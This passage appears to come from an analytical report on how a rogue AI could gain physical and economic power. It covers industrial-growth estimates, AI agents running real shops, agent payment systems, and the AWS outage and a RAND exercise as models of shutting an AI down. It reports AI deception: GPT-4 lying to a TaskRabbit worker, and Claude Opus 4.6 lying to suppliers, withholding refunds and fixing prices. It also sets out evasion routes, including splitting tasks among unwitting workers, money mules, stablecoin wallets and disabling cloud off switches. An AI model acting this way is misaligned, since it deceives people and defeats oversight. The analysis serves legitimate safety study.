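Two years is a slightly pessimistic doubling time, because new factories would start producing before then. If every dollar of output immediately became productive capital and nothing wore out, doubling would take about 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar make different corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The calculation also leaves out the cost of labour, roughly half the total, but they think running factories day and night would more than offset this. They then suppose that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to about a year or less.

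Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot directed by AI might do six times as much work, because it could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, and they estimate its price at about $100,000.

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

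Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too fast, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owner normally recovers that cost over ten years but now has to recover it within one, each robot's price must include ten times as much for the factory. Doubling the robot population in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years. Both problems mostly disappear with a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that half the cost of making a robot now goes on human thinking that AI would do almost for free. This brings the estimate back to about a year.

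The agreement between the two methods is not very impressive, since neither gave one year until it was roughly adjusted. The manufacturing figures leave out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. The robot calculation values labour at today's wage, which would fall once millions of robots were competing for the same work. The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

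### Binder's estimate from the whole supply chain

Binder (2026), who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The paper uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses.

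The principle is easiest to see in an economy with only one industry:

growth rate = (output − materials used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) ÷ value of equipment and buildings

Suppose that making $100 of goods a year uses up $50 of materials and energy and wears out $5 of equipment. That leaves $45, so if the equipment and buildings are worth $75, the industry can expand them at a rate of 60% a year, and they double in about 14 months.

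The calculation finds a mix of 402 industries in which each makes just enough for the others to keep growing. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate that any such mix can sustain. The fastest-growing mix produces much more machinery and metal than today's economy and very few consumer goods. Binder adds robots and AI chips to the equipment that industries must buy, and otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017.

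| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Improved use of existing and older methods | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from *Part 3*, which removes offices that robots don't need and brings back some production methods from as early as 1947, among other changes. Older factories used more workers and less machinery, which is an advantage if robot workers are cheap.

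Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000. At that price, a robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Yet the economy he models still takes about a year to double. The difference suggests that Forethought's robot calculation measures the wrong thing, because once labour is cheap, growth depends on how quickly industry can produce steel, machine tools and power stations.

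Binder's claim that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly seems too strong. In his more technical *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, such an increase raises the doubling time at ordinary factory hours from about 1.2 years to just over two years. The cost of computing is also very uncertain. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of about 10,000. Binder acknowledges in a reply to a reader that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall quickly.

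The annual doubling also describes an economy that has already reorganised itself. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow that fast. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* calculates how quickly a planner could change the mix without reducing what people consume. Machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity and other utilities take years because they are already large and need expensive equipment:

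| Growth in utilities' output | With today's factory hours | With factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. Robots multiply faster, from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years. All these times are counted from when AI can already do every job, and they assume a planner who makes no mistakes. Real investors would waste some money on factories that nobody needed yet. But companies would probably have started building robots and power stations before AI could do everything.

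### How much a head start is worth

The time needed to reach a given number of robots follows from the doubling time:

T = D × log₂(N ÷ N₀)

Here T is the time required, D is the doubling time, N is the number wanted and N₀ is the starting number. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Growing from 100,000 to 1 billion is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes 13.3 doublings. Starting from 10 million, it is a 100-fold increase, which takes 6.6 doublings.

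| Doubling time | Years from 100,000 to 1 billion | Years from 10 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 80 | 40 |
| 2 years | 27 | 13 |
| 1 year | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 year, halving after every three doublings | 5.7 | 4.7 |

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to Forethought. At that rate, starting with a hundred times as many robots saves 40 years. With a one-year doubling time it saves 6.6 years, and if growth also accelerates it saves only about one year. The existing stock of robots therefore matters less in a faster industrial explosion.

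The bottom row assumes that manufacturers get better at making robots as they make more of them. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* uses the example of solar energy, where costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, costs halve after roughly three doublings. Forethought suggests a range of one to five doublings. Growing from 100,000 to 1 billion would take just under two years if costs halve after one doubling, and a little over eight if they halve after five.

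But Todd also mentions industries where costs fell by only 5% per doubling. At that rate, halving costs would take more than 13 doublings, so growth would hardly accelerate before there were a billion robots. Binder's calculation also suggests that most of the capital would be in things other than robots, so power stations and machine tools would have to become cheaper too. Forethought acknowledges that any equipment that improved more slowly could hold back the rest. The figure of 5.7 years therefore seems optimistic.

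Existing machines also count towards the starting number only if they can help make more machines, which robot vacuum cleaners and explosive drones can't. *Part 2* tests whether a planner could speed up the transition by taking apart the United States' existing buildings and equipment, worth roughly $50 trillion. It finds that this would save a few months at most, because people are using most of this capital and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. Today's drones and robots may matter a great deal for what an AI could do in its first week, but they would do little to speed up an industrial explosion.

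The same arithmetic makes it hard to prevent an industrial explosion by limiting investment. In a simplified model in *Part 2*, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into an autonomous sector each year, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

### Whether AI could do all the work

Both estimates depend on an AI that can do any job, including physical ones. Binder thinks an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks. This is a good answer to Lee's complaint about robots' clumsy hands, but it doesn't address his complaint about breakdowns. Still, an owner whose robot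 pays for itself in six weeks could put up with many breakdowns if other robots did the repairs.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is much less optimistic about physical work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that movement and perception are harder for computers than reasoning. In the paper's example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The numbers imply that physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, while the world's compute grows by only 22% a year. That growth rate is very low by recent standards. If compute doubled every year, the gap between the two dates would shrink from about 80 years to 23, and if it quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's recently did, to less than 12. The factor of ten million is only illustrative, but a gap of several years is plausible, and during it the software loop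 could run without an industrial explosion.

Some economists object more generally that a few tasks might always need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. Their model treats tasks as complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another, and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. For example, a factory with unlimited engines can still finish only as many cars as it has sets of brakes.

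Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American economic history and used it to project future growth. In the projection, automation makes growth accelerate, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. These numbers are very preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines already did, and they call this the weak link in their results.

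Binder replies that weak links leave more room for growth than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

The reply works if anyone can do the remaining task. If 5% of workers did it at the start and only another 5% could learn it, output would double and then stall. For example, someone who has lost an office job can't start repairing chipmaking machines the following week. AI instruction would shorten the training, but the last tasks left to people would probably also be the hardest to automate.

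Economists disagree less about what would happen if no such tasks remained. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the theory and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if research were not automated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that with full automation, economic growth would follow the growth of compute and robots, but that with partial automation, the remaining human work would limit output. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, income even becomes infinite in a finite time, although the first 75 years look much like those in the other versions.

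So the main disagreement is about how soon AI could do every job, if it ever can. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation proceeds roughly as it has in the past, whereas Binder starts from the day that AI can do every job, so his tables can't be used to predict when that day will come. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the fair point that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is.

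### Mines, building work and permits

Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* objects that robot factories need materials, which would have to be mined and transported by more robots from the same factories. Input-output tables are a good answer to this because they include mining, transport and every other industry. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Copper miners now work ore with about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900, and may need two or three times as much equipment per tonne as the economy grows. *Part 1* estimates that such costs would lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

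Oil is a bigger problem, because an economy that grew severalfold would use up the cheap reserves, and burning coal instead would badly damage the climate. So Binder also calculates growth with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power.

Delays are harder to deal with than costs. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and much of that time goes on exploration and permits. *Part 3* assumes that advanced AI would eliminate regulatory delays, and that robots working day and night would build as fast as the best projects today, such as Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. But AI can't make governments approve projects, however quickly it designs them.

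*Part 3* also has a simple model that shows how much delays matter:

g = k × e^(−g × L)

Here g is the actual growth rate, k is the growth rate without delays, and L is the time in years between producing equipment and being able to use it. With k at 0.8 a year, output doubles in about 10 months without delays. A two-year delay for all equipment would increase the doubling time to 22 months, a five-year delay to nearly three years, and a ten-year delay to a little over four years.

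That is a considerable slowdown, but industry would still grow by about 17% a year even if everything had to wait ten years. In practice, only some equipment would wait that long, and companies could apply for permits before they needed them. Delays would matter most at the beginning, when the autonomous sector was small and one missing mine or power line could hold up everything else.

Governments could also refuse to allow autonomous factories. Binder thinks this would fail in the long run, because the factories would move to another state or country, and any country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. He is probably right that governments would be tempted to allow them. But building the first ones would take years and many human construction workers, so a government would have plenty of time to notice and stop them on its own territory. Getting every other government to do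 the same would be much harder.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Factories were slow to adopt electric power because it brought little benefit until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, since organisations and laws change much more slowly than software.

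Past economic growth seems to count against a rapid build-up of machines. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, includes the objection that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, the chemical revolution and the arrival of computers. The reply is that AI could replace human labour itself. Binder similarly argues that earlier machines needed workers to operate them, so there was little point in building machines faster than the workforce grew.

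Binder also thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and calls a few years' delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That may be reasonable for predicting when the explosion will happen, but a few extra years between AI that can do the work and factories that no longer need people could make a large difference to whether governments prepare in time.

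As evidence that adoption is getting faster, he notes that people took up generative AI more quickly than the personal computer or the internet. But opening a chatbot account is free and takes a minute, so chatbot adoption is a poor guide to how quickly a steelmaker will replace its furnaces. His better argument is that a new company could build autonomous factories from scratch, without waiting for existing ones to adopt anything, and that an investment of 0.1% of national income would be enough to start.

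Growth also requires demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only between three and four doublings. Beyond that point, continued growth at full speed would probably depend on something like an arms race, or on AI systems that had their own uses for the factories.

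The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* disputes the economic models behind these forecasts, but still predicts an intelligence explosion and a sharp acceleration in technology. It predicts growth higher than most people expect but far below what the models suggest.

### What current robot growth shows

Robot production is already growing quickly in places, but people are building the factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, calculate how long annual production took to double on the trend from 2022 to 2025:

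| Type of robot | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months |
| Drones | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 3.5 years |
| Robot arms | about 8 years |

Manufacturers still make very few humanoid robots and, like Ukraine's drone makers, can buy parts from far larger industries. The fast growth in humanoids therefore doesn't show that robots can build copies of themselves twice a year. Production of robot arms, which do the most factory work, is growing more slowly than that of any other type of robot.

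Denain and Rivière also looked at wars, when governments wanted as much of something as possible. American fighter plane production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War, then nearly tripled every year during it. Synthetic rubber production still took four years to build up from almost nothing. Similar accelerations would give robot arms, drones and wheeled robots doubling times of 10 to 16 months, without help from advanced AI. A one-year doubling time is therefore plausible for robots, but not for the power stations and mines that would have to grow with them.

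A shortage of parts would soon limit production of humanoid robots. Each robot needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes to turn the fast spin of its motors into strong, slow movements at the joints. If manufacturers bought the entire current supply of the scarcest types of gearbox, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in Western countries.

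If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take the equivalent of about 20 very large car factories, with around 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures exclude any help from the robots themselves, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

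## Payments, hired labour and automated services: AI agents running shops

An AI with enough money could pay people to do physical work instead of waiting for robots. It could also buy goods and rent computers. A million dollars would rent 555 chips for a month or pay 25 people $20 an hour for a year of full-time work, and the workers would not need to know that their employer was a program.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its AI model Claude run a small shop as an early test of whether an AI can earn money. Anthropic thinks an AI that could improve itself and earn money on its own would be a striking new actor in the economy and politics. The company adds that criminals could use such an AI to finance themselves.

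### Project Vend

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. It chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and dealt with customers on the office chat system. Anthropic's partner, the startup Andon Labs, charged Claudius by the hour for restocking the fridge. Claudius was less independent than it seemed, because its emails reached no one outside the experiment and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler.

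Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but brought discounts back within days.

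Claudius's strangest error lasted from 31 March to 1 April. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results for the second phase. Newer Claude models ran the shop, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

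Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which was less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it set a quarterly target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20 so far, and said the remaining gap was $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

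Claudius remained easy to fool. It nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958, and it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

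The profits of the second phase are also weak evidence of what an AI would do with unrestricted spending. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to make payments itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly helped them.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

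In April 2026 Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of two businesses. Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona manages a café in Stockholm.

| | Luna's shop | Mona's café |
|---|---|---|
| AI model at opening | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Google Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Sales | about $20,000 in five months | $5,700 in about the first month |
| Fall in budget | just under $40,000 | over $16,000 |

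The shop figures come from etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), and the café figures come from Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

The shop is probably losing more money than its budget suggests. If the budget fell by $40,000 while the shop took in $20,000, Luna spent about $60,000. Running the AI cost around $20,000. Rent is $7,500 a month according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. That would leave $2,500, far too little for all the stock and two employees' wages. Andon Labs presumably pays some of these bills separately, so the real loss must be well over $40,000.

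The café has not recovered either. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the AI often costs as much as the day's revenue or more.

Both agents set up their businesses well. Luna designed the shop's brand, chose the stock and commissioned a mural. Mona arranged electricity and internet, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Both also recruited their own staff. According to Fortune (2026), the café's agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

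They were worse at running the businesses from day to day. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. An Andon Labs employee blamed the repeated orders on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account when placing new ones.

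*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna similarly lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

A better memory would not have fixed all of Mona's problems. The café was throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*. This eliminated the waste, but hungry customers left. By then Andon Labs had switched Mona to a newer model from OpenAI.

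Luna relied on people for more than manual work. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and helped with permits, and that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise, and etailment reports that they had to step in several times over employment law. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. One attendant said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that "it's almost like I'm running the store". Another employee sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because doing so would leave the shop floor unattended.

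Some of the burden fell on people who had never agreed to take part. Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it wanted to change an order, and sent the police a sketch of outdoor seating on a street it had never seen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, calls this unethical and wants a person to check any action that affects outsiders.

These losses are weaker evidence against AI managers than they look. Luna's founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, and many human owners would also fail to cover that rent by selling candles. An AI trying to make money would probably choose a business without premises, such as writing software or committing fraud. Still, Luna's shop took in only about $130 a day, which would not cover the $480 a day it would cost to run the single copy of a large model on eight rented chips considered earlier.

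The agents were better at directing people than at earning money. One employee described Luna as a "decent manager", particularly because it was flexible about time off. An AI with stolen money could hire people without running a profitable business. But Luna's staff work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections. They might not take orders so readily from an unknown employer with no company behind it.

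### What simulated businesses add

Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, in February 2025. An AI started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees, and had to order stock and set prices for months. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude mistook the daily fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

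A harder version followed in November 2025. It simulated a full year of trading and included suppliers who might cheat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make $63,000.

Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and, in a version of the test with competitors, agreed with them to keep prices up. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said of such tests that more ruthless models were more profitable, according to etailment. If so, the kindness that made Claudius and Luna poor shopkeepers may not last, since a developer that trains models to make money could easily train it away.

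In the harder simulation, the best models multiplied their money more than tenfold, while Luna's shop and Mona's café lost money. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models and costs were different. But simulated customers buy according to a formula, which an AI can learn by adjusting its prices, whereas real customers may walk past a shop because it looks empty or keep trying to get a metal cube for free.

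### How an agent pays

An agent can pay with an ordinary card number typed into a web page, as Luna does with its company card. The disadvantage is that the shop and the bank may not know that a program made the purchase, and anyone who steals the number can use it elsewhere. Payment companies have therefore built systems specifically for agents:

- **Card networks.** Mastercard and Visa both announced schemes in April 2025. The agent receives a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within limits the cardholder has set.
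- **OpenAI and Stripe.** Their Agentic Commerce Protocol, from September 2025, lets ChatGPT pass a shop a token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. The shop takes the payment and remains responsible for the order.
- **Google.** The Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, records the customer's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates.
- **Stablecoins.** These are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. With x402, a method that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, a website replies to a request with a price, and the agent's software sends the tokens and asks again. The agent needs no account with the website.

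Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $100. In Google's system, the customer can approve a particular pair, or sign a mandate that lets the agent buy any pair that meets certain conditions while the customer is away. The agent chooses a pair and the shop confirms the price. The customer's bank then checks the account and looks for signs of fraud before approving the payment.

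| | Card payment by an agent | Stablecoin payment by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The cardholder, for one purchase or within limits | Whoever controls the wallet's secret key |
| Who has checked the payer's identity | The bank that issued the card | Possibly nobody |
| Who can stop it beforehand | The agent's operator, the shop, the card network or the bank | The agent's operator or the seller |
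| How the payer can get the money back | A refund, or a dispute through the bank | Usually only a refund from the seller |

It is less clear who pays if the agent buys the wrong shoes. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card purchases to $50, but a purchase by an agent that the cardholder appointed may count as authorised even if the agent ignored instructions. A signed mandate would help settle the dispute because it records what the customer allowed, but it would not help if someone had tricked the customer into signing or an AI had taken over the customer's device.

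The consulting firm McKinsey predicted in 2025 that agents could be involved in $3 trillion to $5 trillion of retail sales a year by 2030. Measured amounts are much smaller and harder to find. The data firm Artemis estimated in March 2026 that x402 was handling about $28,000 a day, and thought much of this was testing or artificial activity. Card networks have far more data on purchases by agents, but they have mostly announced partnerships and first transactions rather than totals. Adobe reported that American shopping sites got nearly eight times as many visits from AI services in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, but most of those visitors were presumably people following a link.

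The low volumes do little to limit a rogue AI, which needs only one working payment method. It could even prefer an ordinary card, because nothing about the payment would show that a program made it.

### Hiring people and using services remotely

The best-known example of an AI getting a stranger's help dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had trouble seeing.

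A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website for it, and the model failed at the larger task of copying itself. Luna and Mona went much further in 2026 by recruiting staff for months of work. Luna did not always tell applicants at first that their boss would be an AI, according to SFist, but when one asked whether he would speak to a person during the interviews, it said no. The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), partly written by AI, adds that Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

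The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents search for people and book them for errands. A Wired reporter who signed up found little work except promoting AI companies. A rogue AI would have more choice on ordinary freelance sites, where many customers already send written instructions to workers they never meet. It could also divide a suspicious project among several people so that each saw only a harmless part.

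Goods are similarly easy to order. Online manufacturers accept a digital drawing of a metal part or circuit board, calculate a price automatically and post the item to the customer. Their engineers may check whether they can make the part, but have little reason to ask what it is for. Someone has to receive the parcel, so the AI would need to hire a person or rent an address.

Services that still work by phone are not much of an obstacle either. Pulse 2.0's *Pine AI* describes a commercial agent that phones and emails companies for its users, for example to recover money they are owed. If the company's help desk also uses AI, the exchange may not involve a person at all. An AI could also use phone calls to break into computer systems. Attackers reportedly got into the systems of the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023 by phoning its computer help desk and pretending to be an employee, and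 an AI could try this on hundreds of companies at once.

Some businesses have begun to resist automated bookings. 24 Kanal's *ШІ-боти почали зривати бронювання в ресторанах* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the restaurant booking site Resy is blocking automated accounts after bots reloaded its pages thousands of times to get tables. Some British restaurants have gone back to taking bookings by phone. This may not keep bots out for long, since a London restaurateur has already had a call from one with an almost human voice. It confirmed that it was a bot when he asked, but other bots might not.

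### Identity checks, spending limits and money laundering

Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to offer outdoor seating through a website that did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedish banks issue to their customers. A BankID check would have stopped Mona, or at least forced it to ask a person. Such a check ties an account to somebody whom a bank has identified, so an AI cannot pass it just by writing or speaking well.

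Banks have to check their own customers too. Meow, an American financial technology company, advertises in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that an agent can register a business and open a bank account for it. There is still a human customer behind the account. By default, agents cannot move money on their own, and the customer sets limits per payment and per day. Sensitive steps go through a secure link outside the chat. Andon Labs has since announced Pion, a platform that also gives agents banking, email and phone access, but so far it is only a preview with a waiting list.

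Spending limits work well against mistakes such as Mona's gloves, but they only slow down an AI that is acting secretly. A limit of $500 a day still allows $182,500 a year, enough to employ four people full-time at $20 an hour. An AI might also get the limit raised by persuading the person who sets it or by using a stolen login.

Rules against money laundering require banks to identify customers, watch for suspicious payments and report them. But banks look for patterns typical of criminals, and small regular payments to freelancers look like those of any small company. The rules also assume the identified customer makes the decisions. An AI could pay someone to open an account and hand over control, as criminals already do with money mules. In the United States, it has become easier to hide behind a front company because the Treasury has, since March 2025, not required American companies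 to report who owns them.

Anyone can create a stablecoin wallet with free software and no identity check. The checks usually come when someone exchanges the tokens for ordinary money at a regulated business, which an AI that pays workers or websites directly in tokens may never need to do. But the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, and a 2025 American law requires issuers to be able to do so.

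A bank or stablecoin issuer can freeze an account within minutes once it knows which one to freeze. That would stop new purchases and wages from the account, but it would not recover delivered goods or undo finished work. An AI with several accounts under different names could keep paying from the others. Freezing a legitimate company's account by mistake would leave its employees without wages.

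## Disconnecting an AI: a cloud outage and RAND's crisis exercise

If nobody knows which bank or cloud accounts an AI is using, people trying to stop it may have to disconnect something larger that many others depend on, such as a whole data centre or a power company's network. An accidental outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 gives some idea of the disruption that would cause.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

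The outage began late on 19 October in northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region according to InfoQ (2025). Software there could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that AWS's customers and many of its own services rely on. Programs look up DynamoDB's location in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses. These addresses change often, so AWS uses other programs to update the directory automatically.

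AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two of these updating programs interfered with each other. One was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other was deleting old lists just then and removed this one, although it was now in use. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the programs could not repair it without human help.

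Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to services that relied on the database, and it later spread from those to others:

| Service | What went wrong | Time from first failure to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Software could not find it | just under 3 hours |
| New rented machines | AWS's management software lost contact with its physical servers | 14 hours |
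| Load balancers, which share out traffic between machines | Automatic checks removed machines that were working | over 8 hours |
| Call centres that use Amazon Connect | Callers got busy tones or silence | 13 hours, on and off |
| Redshift, a data analysis service | Some customers could not query their data | 28 hours |

New machines took so long because the management software has to check every physical server every few minutes, and those checks depend on DynamoDB. When the database came back, the software tried to renew contact with a huge number of servers, but the attempts expired before finishing and added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted some of the management computers.

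The outage also affected people outside AWS, few of whom could have known that they depended on a database in Virginia. Users had trouble with the payment app Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers stopped responding, and some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds could not change the temperature. The outage also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

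Even so, the outage would not have stopped an AI. Machines that customers had already rented kept running, so an AI on rented chips in Virginia could have carried on working, although it would have had difficulty starting new copies there. The AI might even have been harder to switch off. According to AWS, a physical server that had lost contact with the management software could not process changes to customers' machines until contact resumed, and shutting a machine down is one such change. An AI that damaged a cloud provider's management software might therefore disable the normal off switch while its copies kept running.

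Deliberately switching off a whole region would be more disruptive than this outage, because it would also stop the machines that the outage left running. Staff would know the cause from the start, but they would have to restart everything, and the outage suggests that restarting could take much longer than fixing the original problem.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials might have to decide on a shutdown before they knew who or what was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that put players in this position. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator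 played the National Security Advisor.

Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, the players learned of a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. By then investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew what their goals were.

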